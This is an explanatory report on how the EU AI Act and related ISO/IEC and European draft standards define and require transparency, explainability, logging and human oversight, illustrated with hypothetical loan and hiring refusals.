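The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be transparent and some decisions to be explained, but it defines neither transparency nor explainability. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the 68 definitions in the Act as passed in 2024, and none covers explainability, interpretability, transparency or trustworthiness. Legislators revised the list in 2026, but the reasons they gave in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concern only company sizes and the meaning of "safety component".

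A company therefore has to work out from individual articles which duties it has, and to whom. Most of the relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's examples of these include credit scoring that denies people loans and software that sorts CVs, so the systems that rejected Ines and Mara would probably both qualify. However, Article 3 says that an AI system must infer how to generate its outputs, which a scoring formula written by hand probably does not do. Suppose that Ines's lender bought its formula from a supplier that derived it from past loans by machine learning. The supplier is then the provider and the lender is the deployer.

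### What the supplier owes the lender

Article 13 covers what the supplier must give the lender. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the measure used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

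ISO/IEC 12792 lists many of the items that Article 13 requires but makes none of them compulsory. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct, which the ISO/IEC definition of transparency does not. If Mara's hiring software marked women down and the vendor knew it, the vendor would have to warn the retailer, because discrimination is a risk to a fundamental right.

The meaning of "interpret" is less clear. Suppose the instructions state that 20 per cent of past borrowers with Ines's score of 1 failed to repay. The lender can interpret her score as a one-in-five risk of default, but it doesn't know why she scored 1. The supplier has done enough on a narrow reading, but on a broader one the lender must also be able to find out that her missed payments lost her the most points. *Recital 72* supports the broader reading, since it calls for designs that let deployers understand how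 a system works. However, recitals only help courts to interpret the articles and don't create duties.

In the instructions for use, the supplier must describe the system's capability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A supplier could read this as requiring a description only if the system has an explanation feature, and otherwise leave the item out.

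Article 13 gives one measure of how much transparency is enough, which is that it must suit the obligations of providers and deployers in a particular section of the Act. The duty to explain decisions to applicants is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading a supplier could satisfy Article 13 and still leave the lender unable to give Ines the explanation it owes her. A careful lender would cover this in the purchase contract.

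### What the lender's staff must be able to do

Article 14 covers human oversight of a system in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Stopping the system and overriding its output resemble the two kinds of human control in ISO/IEC 25059.

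Suppose the supplier tells loan officers that the system refuses anyone with two missed payments. The system then approves Omar, who has missed two payments but earns €60,000. An officer who believes the rule will think the approval is a malfunction and may reverse it. TS 6254 might accept the false rule as a justification, but the rule would not enable the officer to interpret the output correctly.

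Article 14 requires the provider to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and to build oversight measures into the product only where that is technically feasible. The provider can leave other measures to the lender. For remote biometric identification systems, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. It contains no comparable rule for a refused loan.

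### What the lender owes the applicant

Neither article gives Ines a direct claim. Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

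The lender might answer Ines: "Our software gave you a score of 1. We require 3. A member of staff reviewed the result and refused your application." This answer accurately describes the software's role but gives Ines nothing she could dispute. The lender could still argue that it also gives the main elements of the decision, because the article refers to the lender's decision and not to the software's output.

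A recital again suggests a more generous reading. According to *Recital 171*, a copy of the text published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, likewise calls for explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively. On this reading, the lender would have to mention the missed payments, and Ines could then reply that one of them was her bank's mistake.

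The same recital contains a possible loophole because it describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, whereas the wording in Article 86 is "on the basis of". A lender whose officers weigh the score against several other documents could argue that the article does not apply to it.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the article's practical effect, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already contains an equivalent right.

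### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In February 2025, the EU's highest court explained what the GDPR right involves. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, her credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect an error. An Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision asked the EU court what the agency must do in practice.

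According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely sending her an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

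In the terms of TS 6254, the Court requires a rationale, and a justification is not enough. Ines's lender could tell her that she lost 3 points for missed payments and 1 for her time at her address. It could add that she would have qualified with one fewer missed payment, the kind of comparison the Court recommends. The false rule about two missed payments would not meet this requirement because the lender never applied it. A lender that relied on the looser part of TS 6254 could therefore break the law.

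The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake. ISO/IEC 12792, by contrast, lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure itself.

The GDPR right is narrower than Article 86 in one respect, because it applies only to automated decisions. If a loan officer had weighed Ines's score against other evidence before refusing her, she would probably have to rely on Article 86. The table compares what she would get under each text.

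| Text | Who receives the information | What they receive | Enough for Ines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, transparency | "Relevant stakeholders" | "Appropriate information" about the system | Not necessarily; general facts could suffice |
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | "Humans" | Important factors that influenced the result | Yes, if the lender passes them on |
| TS 6254, explainability | A given audience | Reasons, which may be justifications | Only if the lender chooses a rationale |
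| AI Act, Article 13 | The lender | Information for interpreting and using the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The lender's staff | The means to understand and override the system | Only indirectly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Ines | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, on the reading in Recital 171 |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Ines | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Yes |

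The legal texts give people rights, which the ISO/IEC definitions do not, but they often lack the detail an engineer needs. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) note in *Two Means to an End Goal* that policy texts commonly leave open whether an explanation should be local or global, and whether it should come before or after the decision. Article 86 settles both points for Ines because it concerns one decision that the lender has already made. Article 13 leaves them open, so a supplier could give the lender a general description of the model when the lender needed reasons for individual scores.

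### Explainability in a recital, and the duty to disclose AI

The Act comes closest to defining transparency in *Recital 27*, which cites the seven principles of the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines and describes them as non-binding. According to the sentence quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the Act, transparency means developing and using AI in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means telling people when they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected persons of their rights.

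The recital makes explainability part of transparency, as the 2020 draft of IEEE 7001 does but ISO/IEC 22989 does not. If the retailer published full documentation but could not explain Mara's score, its system would probably fall short under the recital. The recital does not define explainability either, and its word "appropriate" is as open to argument as it is in the ISO/IEC definition.

Article 50 uses "transparency" in yet another sense, to mean disclosing that AI is involved. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to content that AI has generated or altered. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and about AI-written texts on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed them. These duties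 have applied since 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers of content generators already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

If Ines had applied for a loan through a chatbot, Article 50 would entitle her to know that it was a chatbot, but not why the lender refused her. A company that advertises its "AI Act transparency" may therefore have only added a label telling users that they are dealing with AI.

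### How a standard acquires legal effect

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases like "sufficiently transparent" into requirements that a supplier can test. The process has five steps, most of which the European Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards organisations for standards and specifies which legal requirements they should cover. For the AI Act, these are Articles 10 to 15, which include transparency and human oversight, plus Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment.
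2. **Drafting.** The CEN-CENELEC committee JTC 21 writes the text, puts it out for public comment and sends it to a formal vote of the national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers by the time of the reply. They advise on the law but do not draft or vote.
3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its request. Its checklist calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests.
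4. **Citation.** If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, the law presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The checklist shows why JTC 21 could not copy the ISO/IEC definition of transparency into a requirement. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a supplier had complied with it. The Commission had already used the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. One of their main criticisms was about how detailed the technical requirements were.

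A supplier would normally have to show that its system is transparent enough, but under the presumption of conformity, public authorities have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains. *Article 40* limits the presumption to requirements that the standard covers, and each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to requirements in the Act. The only standard cited so far, EN 18286, is about quality management, so a supplier that follows it gains no presumption that its product meets Article 13 or 14.

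Citation also changes a standard's legal status. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials, the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law even though a private body had written it. It also held that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and confirm that the final text complies with the law. The Commission has since moved its references to standards from the Official Journal's notices series to its legislation series. It maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so JTC 21's drafts have no such status.

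If the European Parliament or a member state considers a cited standard inadequate, it can file a formal objection. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

A supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 gains no presumption of conformity, because the Official Journal does not cite that standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 12792 unchanged, but adoption in Europe does not give a standard this presumption without a citation.

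The European Commission could in principle cite an international standard that fitted the law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it attributed the problem with ISO/IEC 42001 partly to the meaning of "risk". Under the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, whereas in ISO's management standards it is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year and the lender loses €20,000 in interest. A manager thinking of the company's objectives might reasonably call this a small risk. Under the Act, the manager would have to consider how the refusals affected the applicants.

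Some of the records prepared for the certificate may still help a supplier show compliance. But the supplier has to make that case itself, and an authority does not have to accept the certificate as proof.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The standards were supposed to be ready well before the high-risk rules applied. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's timeline.

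| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After CEN and CENELEC miss that deadline, the Commission updates the request and sets a new one for August 2025, which they also miss |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act |
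| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, listed in Annex I |

Sources differ on when legislators adopted the postponement. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

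The regulation's stated reasons for the change include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Suppliers of Annex III systems got 16 more months to comply, and makers of Annex I products got 12. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She had already criticised the demands on high-risk systems as excessive.

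The extra time will help suppliers only if the standards are available well before the new dates. If the Official Journal has cited no transparency standard by December 2027, Article 13 will still apply, and each supplier will have to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means and defend that interpretation.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do not meet the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, no suitable standard can have been cited in the Official Journal or be expected there within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a supplier that does not follow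 them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. Once a harmonised standard covering the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the common specifications.

The Commission told the Ombudsman, in reply to questions from September 2025, that it was not planning any common specifications. It was considering guidance instead, which would help suppliers but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

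Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but the European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Who should decide how much is enough

The Act leaves private associations to work out much of what transparency requires. EU product laws have worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards. One advantage is that a committee can revise a test when explanation techniques improve, without the votes in the Parliament and the Council needed to change the Act. The Commission also argues that translating law into specifications needs the expertise of the companies that build AI systems.

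A complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, prompted the Ombudsman's inquiry. The organisation argued that because these standards have legal effects and bear on fundamental rights, they should be written through a process as open and balanced as the rule of law requires. The complaint was partly about who sits on the committee, but it also raises the question of whether the decisions left to the committee are technical at all.

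Some choices in a standard are not technical. The bank in the earlier example expects 150 defaults with a neural network and 200 with a scorecard whose reasons it can state. If JTC 21 required explanations that correctly predict at least 95 per cent of a system's decisions, how to measure that percentage would be a technical question. But the choice between requiring 95 per cent and 80 per cent could determine whether the bank may use the network, and so whether it bears 50 more defaults or its applicants go without reliable reasons. Expertise in machine learning helps to predict these consequences but not to decide which is worse.

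The Commission's checklist makes this harder because it calls for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. A committee that sets a numerical threshold for "sufficiently transparent" is interpreting the law, but without a threshold the choice is left to each supplier.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that sets the threshold too low. But it told the Ombudsman that it is not allowed to interfere with technical content as long as the standard meets the law's objectives. If both 80 and 95 per cent could plausibly satisfy Article 13, the committee's choice would probably stand unless the Parliament or a member state objected. There is therefore a good case for delegating methods of measurement, but a much weaker one for delegating thresholds, which legislators or the Commission could set themselves.

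Courts, rather than standards bodies, will decide what Ines's lender has to tell her, because the Commission's request does not include her right under Article 86, and her GDPR right does not depend on JTC 21 either. This protects her from a weak standard, but courts can be slow. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and it was nearly seven years before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling clarified what "meaningful information about the logic involved" required of lenders.

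## The European draft standards on logging, transparency and human oversight

JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee for AI, is writing a series of standards numbered prEN 18229 on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act cover these subjects, so a supplier will probably look to this series first to learn what "sufficiently transparent" means. Every part is still a draft or a recently opened project, so the wording may change.

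### Why the committee wrote its own texts

JTC 21's work plan of August 2024 says the committee builds on international work wherever possible, to save time and limit divergence. The plan is reprinted in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). JTC 21 had already adopted the ISO/IEC vocabulary, and it was developing the transparency taxonomy and a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, jointly with ISO/IEC. But it declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, with ISO/IEC, which ETUC attributes to "the specificities of the European context".

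*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission raised the same concern about ISO/IEC 42001.

The Joint Research Centre also expected the standards to cover the product as well as the organisation behind it, and to contain requirements. Guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity, so neither TS 6254 nor ISO/IEC 12792 can do so on its own. However, the brief warns that many abstract requirements would be just as unhelpful.

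JTC 21 can add mandatory requirements to an international text that lacks them. The Joint Research Centre suggested doing this with ISO/IEC 12792, provided the final version covered risks to individuals and society. Adding a different concept of risk afterwards is harder, because it changes whose losses count and when a risk is low enough to accept. This may be why the committee shared the work on logging but not on risk management.

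Europe will have two standards on AI risk management, so a contract that refers to "the European standard on AI risk" would be ambiguous. CEN and CENELEC had already adopted the international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, when JTC 21's own text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

### One framework becomes five parts

BSI's *Activation of PWI AI trustworthiness framework* originally proposed the trustworthiness standard as a single document combining "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to AI in any sector, with a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. For example, a general requirement might be to tell deployers how often the system makes mistakes. The lending version could then specify default rates by income group, and the hospital version could specify missed tumours by type of scanner.

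The document was meant to answer five of the Commission's ten requests, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. National experts received a working draft in November 2024 (StandICT.eu, *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework*, 2024). The committee then divided the text several times. The table draws on project listings from the German standards body (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and its Serbian counterpart (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and on the official list from Portail Qualité.

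| Date | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | One working draft for the whole framework |
| May 2025 | Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight; Part 2 on accuracy and robustness |
| March 2026 | A Part 3 on transparency and human oversight |
| July 2026 | Part 1 on logging; Part 2 on transparency; Part 3 on human oversight |
| August 2026 | New projects for Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness |

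Robustness therefore has its own part, which DIN lists as a project begun on 4 August 2026, the same day as the one on accuracy. The renumbering has left DIN's entry for Part 2 with the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a scope statement about transparency, so anyone ordering the draft should check which text they are getting.

The scope statements of Parts 1 to 4 are identical except for their subject. Each part provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for its subject and is not specific to any sector. As in the original proposal, the intended users are mainly organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The scope no longer includes trustworthiness, which now appears only in the series title, or the method for adapting requirements to a context.

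The split lets work on logging proceed without waiting for work on robustness, and the project was already late. The catalogue entry for Part 1 gives February 2025 as the due date for submitting the draft to public comment (the enquiry stage), but JTC 21 did not reach that stage until 28 May 2026.

But separate parts make it harder to deal with conflicts between requirements, which the Joint Research Centre wanted the standards to address. In the earlier example, a bank had to choose between a neural network with fewer defaults and a scorecard whose decisions could be explained. Under the new division, the network's advantage would fall under Part 4 and the scorecard's under Part 2, and the bank might not find advice in either part on how to choose between them.

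### What Part 1 defines

The draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines 26 terms, but not trustworthiness, explainability or transparency. Eleven of the definitions come from the AI Act and one from the EU's regulation on market surveillance. Most of the others come from ISO/IEC standards or JTC 21's other projects.

The drafters copied the Act's definitions closely for a legal reason. If the standard defined "provider" slightly differently from the Act, a company could meet the standard's requirements for providers and still miss a duty that the Act places on it. The drafters therefore list their changes after nearly every borrowed definition. Most are grammatical, such as removing "means the". In the definition of an AI system, they replaced "may" with "can" because "may" grants permission in a standard, whereas the Act only means that some systems adapt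 after deployment.

The draft edits the Act's definition of "substantial modification" in a way that could broaden it. Under the Act, an unplanned change to a system can qualify if it affects compliance with the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. The draft refers instead to "applicable regulatory requirements", which, read literally, includes other laws. If an update to the lender's software breached only a consumer credit law, the supplier might have to log it as a possible substantial modification under the draft, although the Act would not treat it as one. The extra log entry would do no harm, but a supplier that relied on the draft's definition for other purposes could misjudge its legal position.

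The draft's definition of harm is more useful to applicants than the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, and a note adds that this counts "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness", so discrimination against Mara is a harm even if she never finds out about the software. The ISO/IEC definition relies on people's expectations, and people who do not know that software is screening them have none for it to meet.

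### Traceability

Of the terms in Part 1, traceability is the closest to transparency. The draft defines it circularly as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". For Article 12, which covers logging, a note describes it more concretely as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be enough for the provider or a public authority to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

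Ines's refusal shows how such a check could work. Suppose the log records her income of €40,000, two missed payments, two years at her address and a score of 0. The version on the market subtracts two points for each missed payment, so her score should be

4 − (2 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 1

The lender must have been using a different scoring rule. If the penalty had risen to 2.5 points, for instance, the score would be 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, which matches the recorded score.

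The same check works for a neural network, as long as the same input always gives the same output. An authority could run the approved version on the logged data and compare the scores without understanding how the network works. A system can therefore be fully traceable without giving any reason for its decisions. Recital 27 of the Act mentions traceability and explainability together, but Part 1 defines only traceability.

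The note also refers only to the provider and the authority, so only they benefit from it. Other parts of the draft give the lender some support, but nothing in it supports Ines.

### The duty to log

The draft's central requirement is that an AI system "shall" have the technical capability to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. "Automatic" means without human intervention under specified conditions, so a log that loan officers keep by hand would not be enough. An event is a change of state or circumstances, or an expected change that does not happen. If an officer is supposed to confirm each loan refusal within a day and does not, the missing confirmation is an event.

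The provider chooses which events to log, but the logging must serve the purposes in Article 12, such as detecting risks and monitoring the system after sale. The provider must also determine a suitable level of traceability, using a table that links the characteristics of possible harm to specific duties.

The first row of that table concerns irreversible harm. If the provider has identified any hazardous situation that could cause such harm, it must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour that doctors find three years later. The logs would have to be available for at least those three years to establish whether the software or a doctor made the mistake. A company considering only its own costs would probably delete them much earlier.

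Part 1 cannot be used alone because its requirements incorporate three other documents: EN 18286 on quality management, JTC 21's draft on risk management, and ISO/IEC 24970, which covers much of the technical detail. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 includes error codes, timestamps and component identifiers among the information to log but does not impose a fixed format.

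*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) defends this arrangement as a deliberate division of labour: the international text supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the law. Adam Leon Smith is not a neutral observer, since JTC 21's work plan names him as an editor on the logging project. The arrangement avoids writing the same technical rules twice, but a small supplier has to obtain and read four documents to find out what to log.

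### From an article to a piece of evidence

Annex ZA links the standard to the Act by mapping the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they aim to cover. The annex is only "informative", but it has considerable legal importance because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements covered. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that companies commonly mistakenly treat all European standards as equivalent.

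Suppose Ines's supplier wants to show that its software lets the lender monitor how the system operates, one of the purposes of logging in Article 12. The supplier could do this as follows.

| Step | Source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Article 12 | Automatic logging that helps deployers monitor the system |
| General duty | Clause 5.2.1 of the draft | The system "shall" be able to record events automatically, including for monitoring by deployers |
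| Choice of events | Clause 5.5.6 | Events that support the deployer's monitoring |
| Information for the lender | Clause 6.2 | Instructions for use |
| Evidence | The supplier's files and tests | A list of chosen events with reasons, sample logs and test results |

For the test, an assessor could submit an application with Ines's details and have an officer reverse the refusal. The log should automatically record the time, the software version, the data used, the score of 1 and the officer's action. The assessor could also disconnect the service that supplies payment records. If the system kept scoring applicants as though they had missed no payments and the log showed nothing unusual, the lender would have no way of noticing the fault.

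Passing this test would support a claim about Article 12 only. The supplier would still need evidence for Article 13, because a log can record a score accurately without helping a loan officer interpret it.

### Human oversight

Part 3, the draft on human oversight, has clauses on several things that Article 14 requires only in general terms. Its contents list, which DIN published in August 2026, separates three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. For a lender, these could mean checking a monthly sample of refusals, sending every score close to the pass mark to an officer, or having an officer follow decisions as the system makes them.

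The provider also has to consider how quickly a person would need to react. One clause covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, such as a fraud detector that blocks card payments within a fraction of a second. Another covers overload, which matters because an officer with 600 alerts a day is unlikely to examine any of them properly. The Act lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, and other clauses in the draft cover the conditions for doing so and limits to the remaining risk.

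One clause covers support to help "designated persons" (the people assigned to oversee the system) interpret outputs, along with training material. This comes closer to explainability than anything in Part 1 and, like TS 6254, it names an audience. A useful requirement would make the supplier show that loan officers understand why Ines scored 1 and Omar scored 3, while a weaker one could be met with a manual explaining that higher scores are better.

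The draft sensibly separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it, since an officer can attend a course on the bias and still approve whatever the software recommends. A supplier could test for it by giving one group of officers 100 applications, 20 of them with a wrong recommendation, and giving a similar group the same applications with no recommendations. If the first group decided 12 of those 20 cases wrongly and the second group five, the recommendations would be causing errors. The result would mean little without a limit on the acceptable difference, and choosing that limit is again partly a judgement about how much harm to accept.

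Three further clauses deal with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. In ordinary usage, a loan officer disregards Ines's score by deciding without it, overrides it by changing "refuse" to "approve" before the decision takes effect, and reverses it by undoing a refusal that the lender has already sent. These actions need different software functions. A program with an "approve anyway" button may have no way to withdraw a letter or correct a refusal already reported to a credit agency. A fourth clause covers bringing the system to a safe state.

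The draft also has a detailed clause on remote biometric identification, where the Act requires two people to confirm a match. One of its headings is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software would have to block an unconfirmed match. This would be much easier to check than a company policy telling staff to wait for a second opinion. According to DIN, the German public had until 7 October 2026 to comment on Part 3.

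### The part closest to Article 13

Part 2, on transparency, is the most important part for Article 13 and is behind the other two. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described it as a draft on 3 November 2026. DIN dates the German draft edition January 2027. The German edition of Part 3 was dated September 2026 but came out on 7 August, so German comments on Part 2 would open in about December if the interval is similar.

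The catalogue allows roughly a year between the start of the enquiry on Part 1 and its planned publication in May 2027. On the same timetable, Part 2 would appear around the end of 2027, about when Article 13 starts to apply to credit scoring and recruitment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft to skip its final vote after a positive enquiry, which could save some time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission will also do some of its checking earlier, by assessing every requested standard before the enquiry. Even so, suppliers may have to prepare their instructions for use before they know which version will be cited.

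On transparency, the Joint Research Centre expected rules on the scope and structure of documents, and information that is comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable for its audience. That would go well beyond "appropriate information", provided the final text also explains how to test whether the audience understands the information.

Meanwhile, companies and advisers have to find definitions elsewhere. In its November article on Article 13, VDE uses the definition of transparency from the 2020 ISO/IEC report on software testing, which is "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A supplier following that definition might publish its source code and training data, but few lenders could use these to interpret a score, and Article 13 requires instructions that a deployer can understand. VDE takes its definition of explainability from the same report, although SC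 42 has marked that definition as deprecated.

### Duties instead of definitions

Specific duties make compliance easier to check. Two assessors who submit the same loan application should agree on whether the software logged it, but they could easily disagree about whether "relevant stakeholders" had received "appropriate information". Developers can also work out what to build from the duties, which they can't do from any of the ISO/IEC definitions.

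Some vagueness remains, though, because the provider decides what level of traceability is "appropriate" and compiles the list of hazardous situations on which the logging duties depend. If it overlooks an irreversible harm, the table's first row will not lead it to keep logs for longer. According to a note in the draft, a provider may not have identified every risk before sale, and another clause requires it to keep reassessing which events to log. An assessor therefore has to examine the list of hazards before the logs, which takes much the same kind of judgement that the duties were supposed to replace.

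A list of duties can also miss cases its drafters did not foresee. Suppose Mara's retailer replaces its software with an AI agent that searches the web for information about applicants. The agent could log every page it opened and every score it gave, but the recruiters could still be unable to tell which page had lowered Mara's score. A requirement that the system be explainable to recruiters would cover this case without mentioning agents or web pages. It is probably better to combine a broad requirement stating what recruiters must be able to understand with specific duties that supply some of the evidence.

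The title of the series may also mislead buyers. Once Part 1 is published, a supplier that has shown only that its product keeps adequate logs could truthfully advertise that the product conforms to a European standard called "AI trustworthiness framework". Buyers would need to ask for the part number to know what the supplier had shown.

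## How the definitions are drafted and by whom

Experts in working groups draft the definitions, and national standards bodies vote on them. Experts from software companies, ministries or charities usually join through one of these national bodies, which also decides its country's vote. In the United Kingdom, the committee for AI is ART/1. BSI's project page, *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), lists the explainability specification under this committee and has a form for comments.

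### From a proposal to a published text

An ISO/IEC project starts with a proposal. In October 2024, for example, SC 42 discussed a working group's recommendation for a technical specification with a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. SC 42 asked its manager to open a twelve-week ballot on the project, with a draft outline and a Korean expert as the proposed editor, according to the committee's resolutions (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Germany and the United Kingdom objected and Australia and Brazil abstained, but the committee went ahead.

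If the ballot succeeds, the working group writes a working draft and experts comment on it, usually by naming a clause, stating the problem and proposing new wording. The group accepts or rejects each comment. National bodies then comment on a committee draft. An International Standard next goes to a vote as an enquiry draft, and sometimes to a second vote as a final draft. A technical specification has a shorter route, with a vote on a "draft technical specification".

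The best time to change a definition is early, while the working group is still dealing with comments. Suppose a consumer group wanted TS 6254 to stop accepting justifications, which need not reflect what affected a decision. It would have to bring replacement wording to its national committee at that stage. By the final vote, a country that supported the other 60-odd pages could reject the existing wording only by rejecting the whole document.

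### What changed in TS 6254

Two versions of the introduction to TS 6254 show how much a text can change during drafting. The earlier one, which has a 2022 copyright date, is in AI Standards Hub's *Objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models and AI systems*, and the later one is in the ISO/IEC draft of March 2025.

| Subject | Early description | Draft of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Property in the title | Explainability | Explainability and interpretability |
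| Overarching goal | To "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems | To "evaluate" it |
| What users decide | How much to "trust" a system | How much to "rely on" it |
| Use to service providers | "Will be essential" for demonstrating compliance | "Can be essential" |
| State of the vocabulary | Not mentioned | "A certain terminological inconsistency" |

The change of goal matters most. An explanation might reveal that Ines's lender had recorded somebody else's missed payments under her name. That would help her evaluate the system immediately, but the system would be no more trustworthy until the lender fixed it. The new goal is also hard to reconcile with the specification's acceptance of justifications, which need not reflect how a system decides and are therefore poor evidence of whether it deserves trust.

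Replacing "trust" with "rely on" avoids the objection that people can rely on a machine but cannot properly trust it. Changing "will" to "can" fits ISO's rules on verbs and weakens the claim.

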